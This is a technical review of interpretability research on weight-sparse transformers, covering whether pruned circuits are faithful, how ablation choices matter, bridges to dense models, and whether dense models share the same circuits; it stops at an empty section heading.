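
### Why cheap sparsity does not give traceable connections

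| Method | What is sparse | What stays dense | Evidence of readability | Effect on capability | Largest scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU | Activations, approximately | Weights | Interpretable neurons rose from 35% to 60%, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model | Almost none with LayerNorm | 50 billion weights |
| Sparse attention | Links between tokens | Weights and MLP activations | 5 to 97 times fewer links in circuits | Loss rose by 0.02 to 0.05 | 7 billion weights |
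| *Sparse Transformer* | MLP activations | Weights and attention | Descriptions 87% accurate, against 61% for a dense model with equal loss | Equal loss with eight times as many MLP neurons | 5 layers |
| Activation penalty | MLP activations | Weights and attention | Not measured | Loss rose by less than 2%, and the largest model ran faster | 2 billion weights |
| Mixture of experts | Experts used per token | Weights inside experts | Single neurons detect concepts better | Better for the number of weights in use | Tens of billions of weights |
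| One-neuron experts | Neurons used per token | Each neuron's weights, and attention | Related words often use similar neurons | Better at equal compute | 4 billion weights, but 4 layers for readability |
| Steerling-8B | Concepts in use | Layers before the concept module | Predictions traced to named concepts | Cost not isolated | 8 billion weights |
| Weight sparsity | Weights | Table of common token pairs | Circuits 16 times smaller | 100 to 1,000 times more compute | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |

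Other kinds of sparsity each reveal less about a model's computation than weight sparsity does. Sparse attention shows which earlier token supplied some information but not what the information was, because the model still computes it with dense matrices. Similarly, a mixture-of-experts model shows which block handled a token but not how the block reached its result.

Activation sparsity comes closest to making a model readable, because it shows which neurons took part. If only eight neurons are active in each MLP layer of the example transformer from the first section, an active neuron has 16,384 routes back to the active neurons of an earlier MLP layer for one token (8 neurons × 2,048 channels). The next token may activate a different eight, so an explanation that covers every input must include all 16.8 million routes. If instead only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the neuron has about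 17 routes, and they are the same for every input.

A fixed set of connections also lets researchers check or change one connection at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim argue that researchers should explain single weights when they want to find or edit a specific part of a model. In a dense model, a change to one neuron's output can reach every neuron in later layers, even if only a few of them are active in the examples a researcher has examined.

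Researchers can combine these methods. OpenAI's models already have both sparse weights and sparse activations, and Draye and colleagues suggest adding weight sparsity or mixture-of-experts layers to their sparse attention. But adding weight sparsity would bring back most of the hardware cost that the other methods avoid.

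## Do the circuits show what the sparse model really does?

Weight sparsity takes far more computation than the alternatives, and its main benefit is small circuits. These are worth the extra computation only if they are faithful, meaning they describe how the full model computes its answer and not just which answer it gives. In the OpenAI team's main test, a circuit still does its task when every other node is frozen at its average value. But freezing nearly all of a model produces a different model, which may do the task differently.

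Suppose a model must choose between "he" and "she", and three nodes affect the right answer's lead over the wrong one. Node A adds 4 to the lead, node B subtracts 4 and node C adds 2. A and B cancel, so C decides the outcome, and the lead of 2 gives the right answer a probability of 88%. If a search deletes B and C, node A alone produces a lead of 4 and a probability of 98%. This one-node circuit scores higher than the full model, but someone who studies it won't learn about C. *Sparse Transformer* also notes that a circuit can outscore its model if the deleted neurons, on balance, suppress the right answer.

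Such coincidences may be rare, but the search has many chances to find one. There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 nodes out of 10,000, and the search favours choices that give a low loss with few nodes. Gao and colleagues also run it 256 times for each model and task while tuning its settings. Searches of this kind can even find masks, called supermasks, that make untrained networks perform tasks.

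### Drori's replication

Jacob Drori tested this worry in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026), written during an Anthropic fellowship. Drori trained four two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of simple English stories. One was dense, with 1.4 million weights. The other three were sparse and 8 to 32 times as wide. They kept between one weight in 64 and one in 500, leaving each with 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights.

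The models had three tasks:

- **Pronouns.** After "when leo ran to the beach," the model must predict "he", and after a female name "she".
- **Two names.** In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the last word must match the first name. This is a simplified version of a standard test called indirect object identification.
- **Question marks.** The model must end a short sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

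OpenAI's main result mostly held up when Drori tested it. On the two pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the question mark task, only two of the three had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The comparison is rough because Drori counted nodes where OpenAI counted edges, and did not give the models equal numbers of nonzero weights.

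The circuits also looked easy to understand. In one circuit for the two-name task, an attention head attends mainly to the start of the prompt, where the first name is. It copies a signal for the name's gender to the end of the prompt, where a node lowers the score of "him" if the name was female. This is a sensible way to do the task, but Drori worked it out from activations in the pruned model. Four further experiments tested whether the full model works the same way.

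### Four signs of unfaithful circuits

Drori first replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense version, in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the right token a probability of about 95% across the whole vocabulary. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

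The full model does represent the gender of names, so not everything in this circuit is an artifact of the search. But turning a female name into a second "when" serves no purpose in the model, and the search apparently assembled that step from parts that normally do something else. The threefold difference in size is somewhat reassuring, since real tasks seem to need fewer nodes. But a circuit's size is hard to judge without a nonsense task for comparison, because thirty nodes would have looked like a success if Drori had not known that the task was meaningless.

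The second experiment examined attention in a pronoun circuit whose attention nodes all belong to a single head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains no query or key nodes, so its head attends equally to every token. It still works because its only value nodes are active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere, so averaging them over the whole prompt yields mostly information about the name. A reader of this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name, but locating it is an important part of what the full model does.

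Third, pruning changed what some nodes represented. One node in a two-name circuit was negative on female names after pruning, but in the full model it was positive on male names. Another seemed to encode the first name's gender at the end of the prompt and adjust the score of "him" accordingly, but in the full model its activation at that point didn't depend on the first name. A third node separated questions from statements only in the pruned model.

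This can happen because a node's activation depends on the nodes that feed it, and pruning removes most of those. Something similar happens when engineers prune models to make them smaller. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) removed the 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons with the smallest weights. All 26 attention heads in a well-studied circuit for choosing between two names survived. But the heads that normally promote the right name now suppressed it, and the model chose correctly only 17.7% of the time.

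A simple precaution is to check what each node does in the full model. The channel that determines the closing quotation mark passes this check, but only some of OpenAI's nodes do.

The last experiment tested circuits on prompts that the search had not used. Drori pruned a model on prompts with one male and one female name. Matching the gender of the first name, which is the real task, gets all of these right, but so does choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The second rule fails when both names have the same gender. For example, after "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", it gives "her" instead of "him".

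The full model gave the right pronoun 89% of the time on mixed prompts and 81% on same-gender ones, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori then ran the search 100 times with different random starting points and data orders. In 77 runs, the circuit reached OpenAI's target loss of 0.15. On same-gender prompts, many of those 77 circuits assigned the right answer a probability near zero, so they used only the wrong rule.

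Adding same-gender prompts to the search would probably prevent this particular mistake, but researchers can do that only for ambiguities they have thought of. The variation between runs is a separate problem, because chance determined which of two incompatible explanations the search produced for the same model, task and settings. A researcher who ran it once would not have known that the other explanation existed.

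### How normalisation can amplify a remnant

Drori also found a way for a pruned model to get a good score from very little. Before a transformer converts its final list of numbers into predictions, it applies layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which divides the numbers by their typical size. LayerNorm also scaled faint activations back up in the SoLU models.

Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 10. If the typical size of the numbers in the list is 5, dividing by it gives a rescaled score of 2. A circuit that keeps only five of these nodes has a total of 0.5. But pruning has also removed most of the other activity, so the typical size might be only 0.1, which makes the rescaled score 5. The circuit then gives the right answer a higher rescaled score than the full model did, with only a twentieth of the nodes that contributed to it.

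Drori confirmed that the numbers in the final list were smaller in the pruned model. To block the effect, Drori recorded the divisors that the full model used on each text and made the pruned model use them too. In the example, the circuit's score would then be 0.5/5 = 0.1, so the search would have to keep many more nodes. With the recorded divisors, the circuits became much larger at any given loss.

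However, freezing the divisors did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. It led to circuits that did better on same-gender prompts in the sparse model with 3,072 channels, but worse in the one with 1,024. Drori found this surprising and suggested that the search settings might explain it, because all 100 runs for a model shared one tuned set, which could have been lucky or unlucky. Drori still thinks freezing is right in principle, because it removes one way to cheat.

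OpenAI's models use a variant of layer normalisation that also divides activations by their typical size, so their circuits could benefit in the same way. The OpenAI team does not report testing them with the divisors frozen.

### Causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues had already written that their circuits were not fully faithful. Their standard was causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* as a method for testing explanations of neural networks. As Gao and colleagues describe it, an explanation has to meet two conditions.

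The first is that swapping two activations that supposedly mean the same thing must not affect performance. In the circuit that closes strings, for example, a positive value on one channel means "double quote". Replacing the value from one double-quoted string with the value from another should therefore change nothing, even if one is 3 and the other is 8.

The second condition is that replacing a supposedly irrelevant node's activation with its activation on any other text must not affect performance. Mean ablation is a weaker test. Suppose an irrelevant node is 0 on half of all texts and 10 on the rest. Mean ablation holds it at 5, so the circuit isn't tested against that variation. Under causal scrubbing, the node switches randomly between 0 and 10 while thousands of others also vary, and the circuit has to work despite the noise. In early experiments, the OpenAI team found this condition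 much harder to meet than mean ablation, even without the first condition.

The test that forced every node to take only two values gives an idea of how far the circuits met the first condition. For each node, a program chooses a threshold and two values, then sets activations below the threshold to the lower value and the rest to the higher one. It introduces this change gradually, starting from the node's normal behaviour and making the response steeper until it becomes a step between the two values.

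The model could still do many of the tasks after this treatment, but not all of them. The node that tracks bracket depth needs three values, and some attention keys grow steadily through a text so that the model attends more to recent tokens. The team still considers such nodes understandable.

### The defence of mean ablation

According to Gao and colleagues, Chan and colleagues object that mean ablation can put a model into a state that never occurs naturally, affect the measured performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the model may depend on. Gao and colleagues answer that an unnatural state should hurt a circuit much more often than it helps. Mean ablation should therefore tend to make circuits look larger than they are, and the model look less interpretable than it is.

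That is reasonable for nodes deleted at random, but less convincing when a search has chosen the nodes, because the search keeps the rare combinations in which deletion helps. Such a search found Drori's circuits for the nonsense task and the wrong rule, although it used zero ablation.

To address the third objection, the team relies partly on the removal test, in which deleting only the circuit severely harms the full model's performance on the task. Removing larger circuits made performance slightly worse. The test rules out a circuit that the full model doesn't use, but it would not expose the one-node circuit in the earlier example. Deleting A while keeping B and C makes the right answer trail by 2 and lowers its probability to 12%. Node A therefore looks both sufficient and necessary, although C determines the outcome in the full model.

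A circuit gives better evidence when it predicts something new about the full model. The bracket circuit suggests that the model judges nesting by averaging its bracket signal over the text so far. If so, stray open brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make a flat list look nested, while a very long list should dilute the average and make a nested list look flat. Both tricks fooled the model. The second worked on the unpruned model, and the errors closely followed the activation of the channel that carries the average.

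Similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists, so that failure alone could have other causes, but its link to the specific channel is harder to explain that way. Drori's wrong-rule circuits failed this kind of test because the full model didn't behave as they predicted on new prompts. Gao and colleagues report such a test for only one of the three circuits they traced by hand.

### Zero or mean?

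Unlike OpenAI, Drori replaced deleted activations with zero instead of their average, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori writes that, in hindsight, using the average might have given more faithful circuits. It would also have required about 100 nodes to match a pronoun to a name, far more than Drori had hoped. The four experiments therefore show what this kind of search can do, but they don't establish that OpenAI's circuits have the same faults.

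It is also unclear which method generally gives smaller circuits. One researcher who replied to Drori's post had usually found the opposite in their team's experiments. The same researcher called the evidence that nodes and attention patterns change after pruning "very crisp".

The choice of replacement value matters because each removes different information. If a node is always near 5 when the next word should be a name, zero ablation removes the information that a name comes next. Averaging over prompts that all call for a name preserves it, so the circuit needs to explain only which name it should be. Averaging over general text, as OpenAI does, removes much of it. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways in which ablation experiments differ, and a commenter on it writes that "the ablation determines the task."

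*CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, examines a circuit for refusing harmful requests. When the researchers replaced activations with ones from a contrasting prompt, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. But under a harsher form of ablation, the circuit's score fell below the level for harmless requests, so it leaned towards complying.

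A third option is to replace each deleted activation with the constant that gives the lowest loss. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) reports that this produces smaller and more accurate circuits than earlier methods. These improvements don't prove that the circuits are more faithful, because zero ablation also made circuits smaller in Drori's results. Choosing constants to reduce the loss can also improve the search's score without bringing the circuit closer to the model's own computation.

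### Letting an opponent choose the deletions

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results give little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. The weight-by-weight comparison in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, which doesn't depend on pruning, also favoured sparse models. It removed only one weight at a time, so there was no search that could have assembled a new mechanism.

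Drori wants researchers to find a good measure of faithfulness, change the pruning method so that its circuits score well on that measure, and then check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Finding a good measure is already difficult. Drori tried ranking nodes by how much the task loss rose when each was deleted, then counting how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly, but the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects that they merely keep the model's activations in their normal range.

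A researcher who works on splitting model weights into simpler parts suggested another repair in reply to Drori. The search still chooses which nodes to keep, but it no longer deletes all the others together. Instead, a second program, the adversary, looks for the combination of deletions among them that does the most damage. In the three-node example, if the circuit contained only A, the adversary would delete C and leave B. The lead would drop to 0, no better than a coin toss. The smallest circuit that keeps the full model's lead of 2 whatever the adversary deletes contains A and C, so the search can no longer omit C, the node that decides the outcome.

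Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested this idea on a dense model with 67 million weights. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 simple parts, then searched for those that predict "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

| How the search deletes the other parts | Parts kept | Probability of "her" under attack |
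|---|---|---|
| All at once | 6 | below 0.0005 |
| By random amounts | 14 | below 0.0005 |
| Random amounts and an adversary | 150 | 0.443 |

Without an attack, the six-part circuit gives "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. It also makes sense to a reader, because one path carries the fact that a princess is female and another detects a verb that is likely to be followed by a pronoun. Both paths also appear in the larger circuit, so the small one is not wrong about them. But it leaves out parts that suppress other predictions, and random deletions did not reveal this.

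A second example shows how misleading the usual test can be. After `<u, v`, the model gives the closing bracket `>` a probability of 0.547. Removing one attention layer's contribution at the last token from the full model lowered that probability to 0.015. Removing the same contribution from a 158-part circuit, with everything outside the circuit deleted, left the probability close to 1, so by that test the layer does nothing. When an adversary instead chose the deletions outside the circuit, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

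The adversary can also be too strong. A large network contains many faint influences that normally cancel out, and an adversary that selects enough of them can break even a good explanation. The researcher who replied to Drori therefore makes the adversary use the same deletions for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't exploit the noise in each one. Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer to how strong an attack an explanation should withstand. Their split of the model into parts holds up fairly well when the adversary gets 20 steps to improve its attack, but fails completely when it gets 160 steps.

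As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published this test on a weight-sparse model. OpenAI's sixteenfold advantage might hold under this test, since stricter pruning would probably enlarge the circuits of dense models too. But the princess circuit grew from 6 parts to 150, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand all 150. If sparse circuits grew by a similar factor, the 12-node diagram for closing a string would have about 300 nodes.

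## Do dense models use the same circuits?

Even a faithful circuit describes only the model it came from. The most capable models are dense, and Gao and colleagues expect them to stay that way because chips handle scattered weights inefficiently. They consider it infeasible to train such a model in sparse form or to fully interpret one with their method. If they are right, sparse models will help researchers interpret the most capable models mainly by showing them what to look for.

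Gao and colleagues think it plausible that transformers learn "universal circuit motifs", patterns of computation that recur in sparse and dense models of every size. They would like to train a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and collect the motifs they find. They also suggest training a sparse stand-in for a dense model on a narrow but important kind of text, such as text involving deception or refusal. In a forum post about the work, they call their results on dense models preliminary and say their main hope is a fully interpretable model of moderate size.

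### Similar errors can have different causes

Sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly. Gao and colleagues compared the models' losses token by token and found a strong correlation, about as strong as that between two dense models trained from different random starting weights.

Some of this correlation comes from the text itself. Any competent model can predict the colon after `else`, but none can reliably predict the name of a new variable. The result makes it unlikely that sparse models learn very different parts of Python from dense ones, but it doesn't show whether they use the same method for a task such as closing a bracket.

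The attack on the bracket circuit is more specific. The sparse model averages its bracket signal over the text, so a long list dilutes it. Two open brackets among 200 tokens give an average of 0.01, less than the 0.05 from a single bracket among 20. Gao and colleagues found that long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability. Studying a sparse model thus revealed a weakness in dense ones, which is useful even if the dense models fail for a different reason.

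But the dense models may have failed for a different reason. Suppose a dense model uses attention to look for the outer bracket instead of averaging brackets. If that bracket scores 4 and every other token scores 0, it gets 58% of the attention among 40 other tokens, but only 12% among 400. This model would also lose track of the outer bracket in a long list. Both mechanisms are vulnerable to long lists because attention shares have to add up to 1, however many tokens there are.

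To show that the dense models also average brackets, researchers would have to find a signal inside them that tracks their errors, as the averaging channel tracks the sparse model's errors.

### How bridges connect two models

Gao and colleagues tried to link the internals of sparse and dense models by training a sparse model to follow the computation of an existing dense one. They connected the two with bridges, which are learned maps that translate one model's activations into the other's. Each attention layer and each MLP layer has a bridge before it, so a four-layer model, which has four of each, needs eight bridges.

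Each bridge has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the dense model's residual stream by a matrix and keeps only the results farthest from zero, which gives an estimate of the sparse model's residual stream. The decoder uses another matrix to convert the sparse model's residual stream back into the dense model's. Gao and colleagues point out that this is a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary entries are the sparse model's channels. Unlike the entries of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, these channels belong to a working model, so researchers can trace the weights between them.

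The team trains the sparse model and the bridges together. They keep the ordinary pretraining loss because the sparse model still has to predict text well, and they add three losses that tie it to the dense model.

The reconstruction loss measures how far the translated activations are from the real ones, in both directions and relative to their size. A low loss isn't enough, because a small part of the activations can matter a lot. If the type of quotation mark accounted for only 1% of the variation, a bridge could lose it completely and still have an error of only about 1%, but the model receiving the translation could no longer close strings correctly.

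The other two losses therefore test whether one model can continue from the other's activations. In one kind of hybrid run, the dense model processes the text up to a bridge, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes. In the other, the sparse model starts, the decoder translates its activations, and the dense model finishes. Training pushes both hybrids' predictions towards those of the dense model alone.

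The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the predictions differ, and is zero when they are identical. For example, if the dense model gives a single quote a probability of 0.9 and a double quote 0.1, while the hybrid gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

Each hybrid run switches between the models only once. With eight attention and MLP layers in total, there are 256 (2⁸) ways to choose which layers come from which model, but only eight places to switch in each direction. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on every combination, and they treat the single switches as an approximation of that.

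Before every layer, bridges require the sparse model to hold information from which the dense model can continue, which is stricter than requiring similar final answers. Within a layer, however, the sparse model can still use different neurons and connections from the dense model.

### Steering a dense model through a sparse one

Gao and colleagues tested bridges in two experiments on the same four-layer dense model. In each, they pruned a bridged sparse model to find a circuit, then hand-picked a node that seemed important and meaningful. They changed the node's activation, translated the change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model.

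The first experiment used the string-closing task. The bridged model's circuit resembled the nine-edge one described earlier. The team chose a channel that carries the type of quotation mark into the last attention layer. They gave the dense model a double-quoted string and tried to make it behave as if the string were single-quoted.

To do this, they subtracted the sparse channel's activation in the double-quoted text from its activation in a single-quoted version, token by token. For example, if the activation at the opening quote is 3 for a double quote and −3 for a single quote, the difference is −6. They then multiplied the difference by the decoder's weight from the sparse channel to each channel of the dense model. If the first two weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the changes to the first two dense channels are −3 and 1.2. They also rescaled the weights, because bridges translate activations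 before normalisation and the team made its changes afterwards. They multiplied all the changes by a steering strength between 0 and 1 and added them to the dense model's activations. Steering steeply increased the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote.

The second experiment had a weaker effect. In Python, `while True` needs a colon after it, but `return True` is followed by a new line. Another sparse model, bridged to the same dense model, had a channel that was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. The team gave the dense model code ending in `return True` and shifted this channel towards its value for `while True`. The dense model became more likely to predict a colon, but the probability rose less steeply than in the first experiment. Gao and colleagues say this is consistent with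 partly editing the dense model's information about how the line should end.

These experiments show that some sparse channels correspond to patterns in the dense model that affect its predictions in the expected direction. They don't show how the dense model computes the type of quotation mark, or which of its weights use the result. The team could have found a pattern to steer with without a sparse model, by subtracting the dense model's activations on one text from its activations on the other. Because training made the two models easy to translate between, their similarity is weak evidence that separately trained models share circuits.

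Separately trained models can also be easy to translate between. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) connected the residual streams of language models of different sizes with affine maps, which multiply by a matrix and add a constant. The maps worked well enough to transfer sparse autoencoders between models, and the researchers concluded that small and large models represent information in very similar ways. But two models can represent the same information without computing it in the same way.

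### Bridges since 2025

Researchers don't appear to have published any larger bridge experiment by late 2026. The 2026 conference abstract by Gao and colleagues still calls the results on dense models preliminary. Drori released code that can train bridges, but *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports no results from them. One small bridged model, *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625* by asher577, is available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but its page gives no results. The model has two layers, with one weight in 64 nonzero, and was trained on 3 billion tokens of simple stories alongside one of Drori's dense models.

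Gao and colleagues also suggest comparing a dense model with its bridged sparse partner to study interference, the harmful connections that superposition may create in dense models. For example, the note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a strong connection from the token "IN" to a token that never follows it in the training text.

The main obstacle is that a sparse model would need far more compute than a dense model to reproduce everything the dense model does. A sparse model restricted to a narrow kind of text would need less compute, but would leave the rest of the dense model's behaviour unexplained.

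The sparse model might also differ from the dense one in important ways. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn that studying a separately trained representation can introduce a "fidelity gap" between it and the original model. They instead split the dense model's own weight matrices into sparse factors.

### Do the same connections matter?

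Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, directly compared circuits in sparse and dense models. They trained transformers with 416 million weights to write the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked mathematics. For example, a model might have to prove "*p* and *q*" from proofs of *p* and *q*. Some models were dense, and others had 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of their weights at zero.

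All the models did the basic version of the task well after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Average accuracy was 94% for the dense models, 96% at 75% sparsity and 98% at 90% sparsity.

Sheng and Fu then used pruning to find circuits and scored the connections in each. They grouped connections by layer, by the kinds of component they join, and by whether those components also take part in simpler proofs. For each pair of models, they compared the ten highest-scoring groups from each model. They measured overlap as the number of groups on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. If two lists of ten share three groups, for example, the overlap is 3/17, or 0.18.

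| Sparse model compared with a dense one | Overlap of connection groups | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of weights at zero | 0.287 | 0.215 |
| 50% | 0.326 | 0.186 |
| 75% | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| 90% | 0.167 | 0.109 |

The chance figures come from drawing groups at random, with high-scoring groups more likely to be drawn. At 75% sparsity, the overlap was no higher than chance. The other sparse models overlapped with the dense model more than expected by chance, but each row compares only one pair of models, and the overlap doesn't fall steadily as sparsity rises.

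Most of the measured overlap in attention heads between the dense and 75%-sparse models came from how the program broke ties. When Sheng and Fu listed the ten heads with the most connections in each circuit, the two models had an overlap of 0.666, or about eight heads in ten. But many heads had the same number of connections, and the program broke ties by choosing the head that came first in its numbering, so it tended to fill both lists with the same heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

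The models may still use the same kinds of heads despite this low figure, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads, along with all their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. Two models could therefore have heads that do the same job under different numbers, and the comparison would count them as different. The same problem affects Sheng and Fu's test of single weights, which found no overlap between the two models' ten highest-scoring weights. Their comparison of connection groups is more informative because it doesn't depend on the numbering of heads or neurons.

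The study also provides little evidence about the extreme sparsity that makes OpenAI's models readable. Sheng and Fu's models have 75% of their weights at zero, but each MLP neuron still has about 512 inputs, so the models can spread concepts over many channels. At OpenAI's most extreme sparsity, a neuron would have about two inputs. Greater sparsity might make circuits less like those of dense models, because it restricts the model more, or it might reveal the same underlying steps more clearly.

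The models may also have learned shortcuts instead of general methods of proof. In a test of dense and 75%-sparse models, putting the goal first reduced accuracy from 96% to 3%. Two models might be more likely to differ in shortcuts like these than in a method that works for every format.

### Two dense models also differ

A low overlap is surprising only if dense models overlap much more with one another. Sheng and Fu found an overlap of 0.363 between dense models trained with different seeds, so the models shared about five of their top ten connection groups. Repeating the search on a single model gave 0.78 to 0.80, or nearly nine groups in ten, so randomness in the search probably doesn't explain most of the difference between the dense models.

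By this measure, the 50%-sparse model resembled a dense model almost as much as another dense model did, while the 75%- and 90%-sparse models resembled it less. But these figures are hard to compare because the overlap expected by chance varies. In a separate test with four-layer models, for example, the overlap between a dense and a 75%-sparse model was 0.41, but chance alone would have given 0.39.

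In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) avoided the numbering problem by matching heads by which tokens they attend to. They trained 26 dense transformer designs up to 50 times each, using different seeds. For each head in one copy, they used 100 prompts to find the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy. A similarity score of 1 means the two heads distribute their attention in the same proportions.

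In an eight-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least consistent, and longer prompts lowered the scores. Even a high score doesn't guarantee that two heads do the same job, because they could attend to the same token but copy different information from it.

This variation depends partly on how developers train the models. Bali and colleagues found that switching from the Adam training method to AdamW, which keeps weights from growing too large, made heads in deeper models more consistent and barely changed perplexity. OpenAI already uses AdamW for its sparse models. The residual stream was also more consistent than the heads that write to it, so models can arrive at similar information through different heads.

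### The same method with different parts

A circuit's algorithm may recur more reliably than the particular components that carry it out. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked circuits through training and across model sizes, including the well-studied circuit for choosing between two names. Individual components changed, sometimes late in training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The study concludes that circuits in small models can be informative about larger ones.

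Sheng and Fu give an example in which a sparse and a dense model follow the same broad steps using different components. When proving that either "*p* and *q*" or *r* is true, both models read information early, select the relevant parts in the middle layers, and write the result through attention in a late layer. The example is only an illustration, and such a general description could fit many circuits.

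A dense model might even contain the same features as a sparse one without having any matching neurons. For example, each neuron in the dense layer that learned to imitate a layer of the *Sparse Transformer* model mixes about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons.

If this is typical, a circuit from a sparse model could suggest which steps to look for in a dense one, but not which neurons carry them out. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* found that larger models use more components for the same task, so the search would also get harder as models grow.

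## Can ordinary models be understood without sparse training?

A developer who could read an ordinary dense model directly would have little reason to train a sparse one. Most researchers gave up on reading dense models neuron by neuron because single neurons seemed to have too many meanings. They turned to sparse autoencoders and similar tools, which translate a model's activations into a longer list of features. Several studies from 2026 argue that neurons are easier to understand than researchers thought.

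### A grammar circuit made of neurons

Arora and colleagues looked for neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with 8 billion weights. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "like" instead of "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". The researchers estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the model's preference for the right verb, kept the highest-scoring neurons and froze the rest at their average activations.

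They called a circuit faithful if it preserved the full model's preference. Suppose the right verb leads the wrong one by 4 points in the full model, by 0 when every neuron is frozen, and by 3.6 when only the circuit is active. Its faithfulness is then 3.6/4, or 90%. They also tested the reverse, freezing the circuit and leaving the other neurons active, which should make the preference disappear. Of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, about 100 were enough to control its choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests.

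Earlier studies had found much larger circuits, partly because they examined each MLP layer's output after the layer had mixed its neurons together and written the result to the residual stream. Examining the neurons before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Also using a better method for scoring neurons made them about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, without the need to train an autoencoder.

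Drori's criticism of OpenAI's circuits applies less strongly to those found by Arora and colleagues. They ranked the neurons instead of searching through combinations of them, so they were less likely to assemble a mechanism that the full model doesn't use. But they still tested the circuits by freezing everything else in the model at once.

The connections were much harder to reduce than the neurons. Even after limiting the search to 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. OpenAI's circuits typically have hundreds or thousands of edges, but the counts aren't directly comparable because an edge here can pass through many weights instead of one.

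In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched groups that Anthropic researchers had found in a different model. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. But the explanation leaves out more than 200 of the important neurons, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

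### Goodfire's case against superposition

Cammarata makes the broader claim that neural networks are "already clean" and that researchers misread the evidence that these networks tangle unrelated concepts together. Cammarata helped produce some of that evidence as a co-author of *Zoom In*, and describes the new essay as a working hypothesis. Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability products and has held talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

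*Zoom In* showed a car detector in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread its signal over several unrelated dog neurons, and suggested that the network was storing the car there so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and doesn't know of another published circuit of this kind. Another famous neuron responds to both cats and cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both.

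Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the retrained one. If the original neurons had been hard to interpret because there were too few of them, these changes should not have fixed the problem.

Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, rather than a larger number of unrelated concepts as superposition predicts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for different kinds.

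Cammarata attributes most of the remaining double meanings in language models to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related cases. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its meanings were unrelated.

These findings weaken the case for superposition in InceptionV1, but they don't rule it out in language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also explains that superposition is different from neurons having several meanings. For example, two neurons have enough room to represent French and chess separately, but one could store their sum and the other their difference. Each neuron would then respond to both concepts, yet later neurons could recover both exactly. A model could also have superposition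 in its residual stream even if each of its neurons had a single meaning.

### What 90% means

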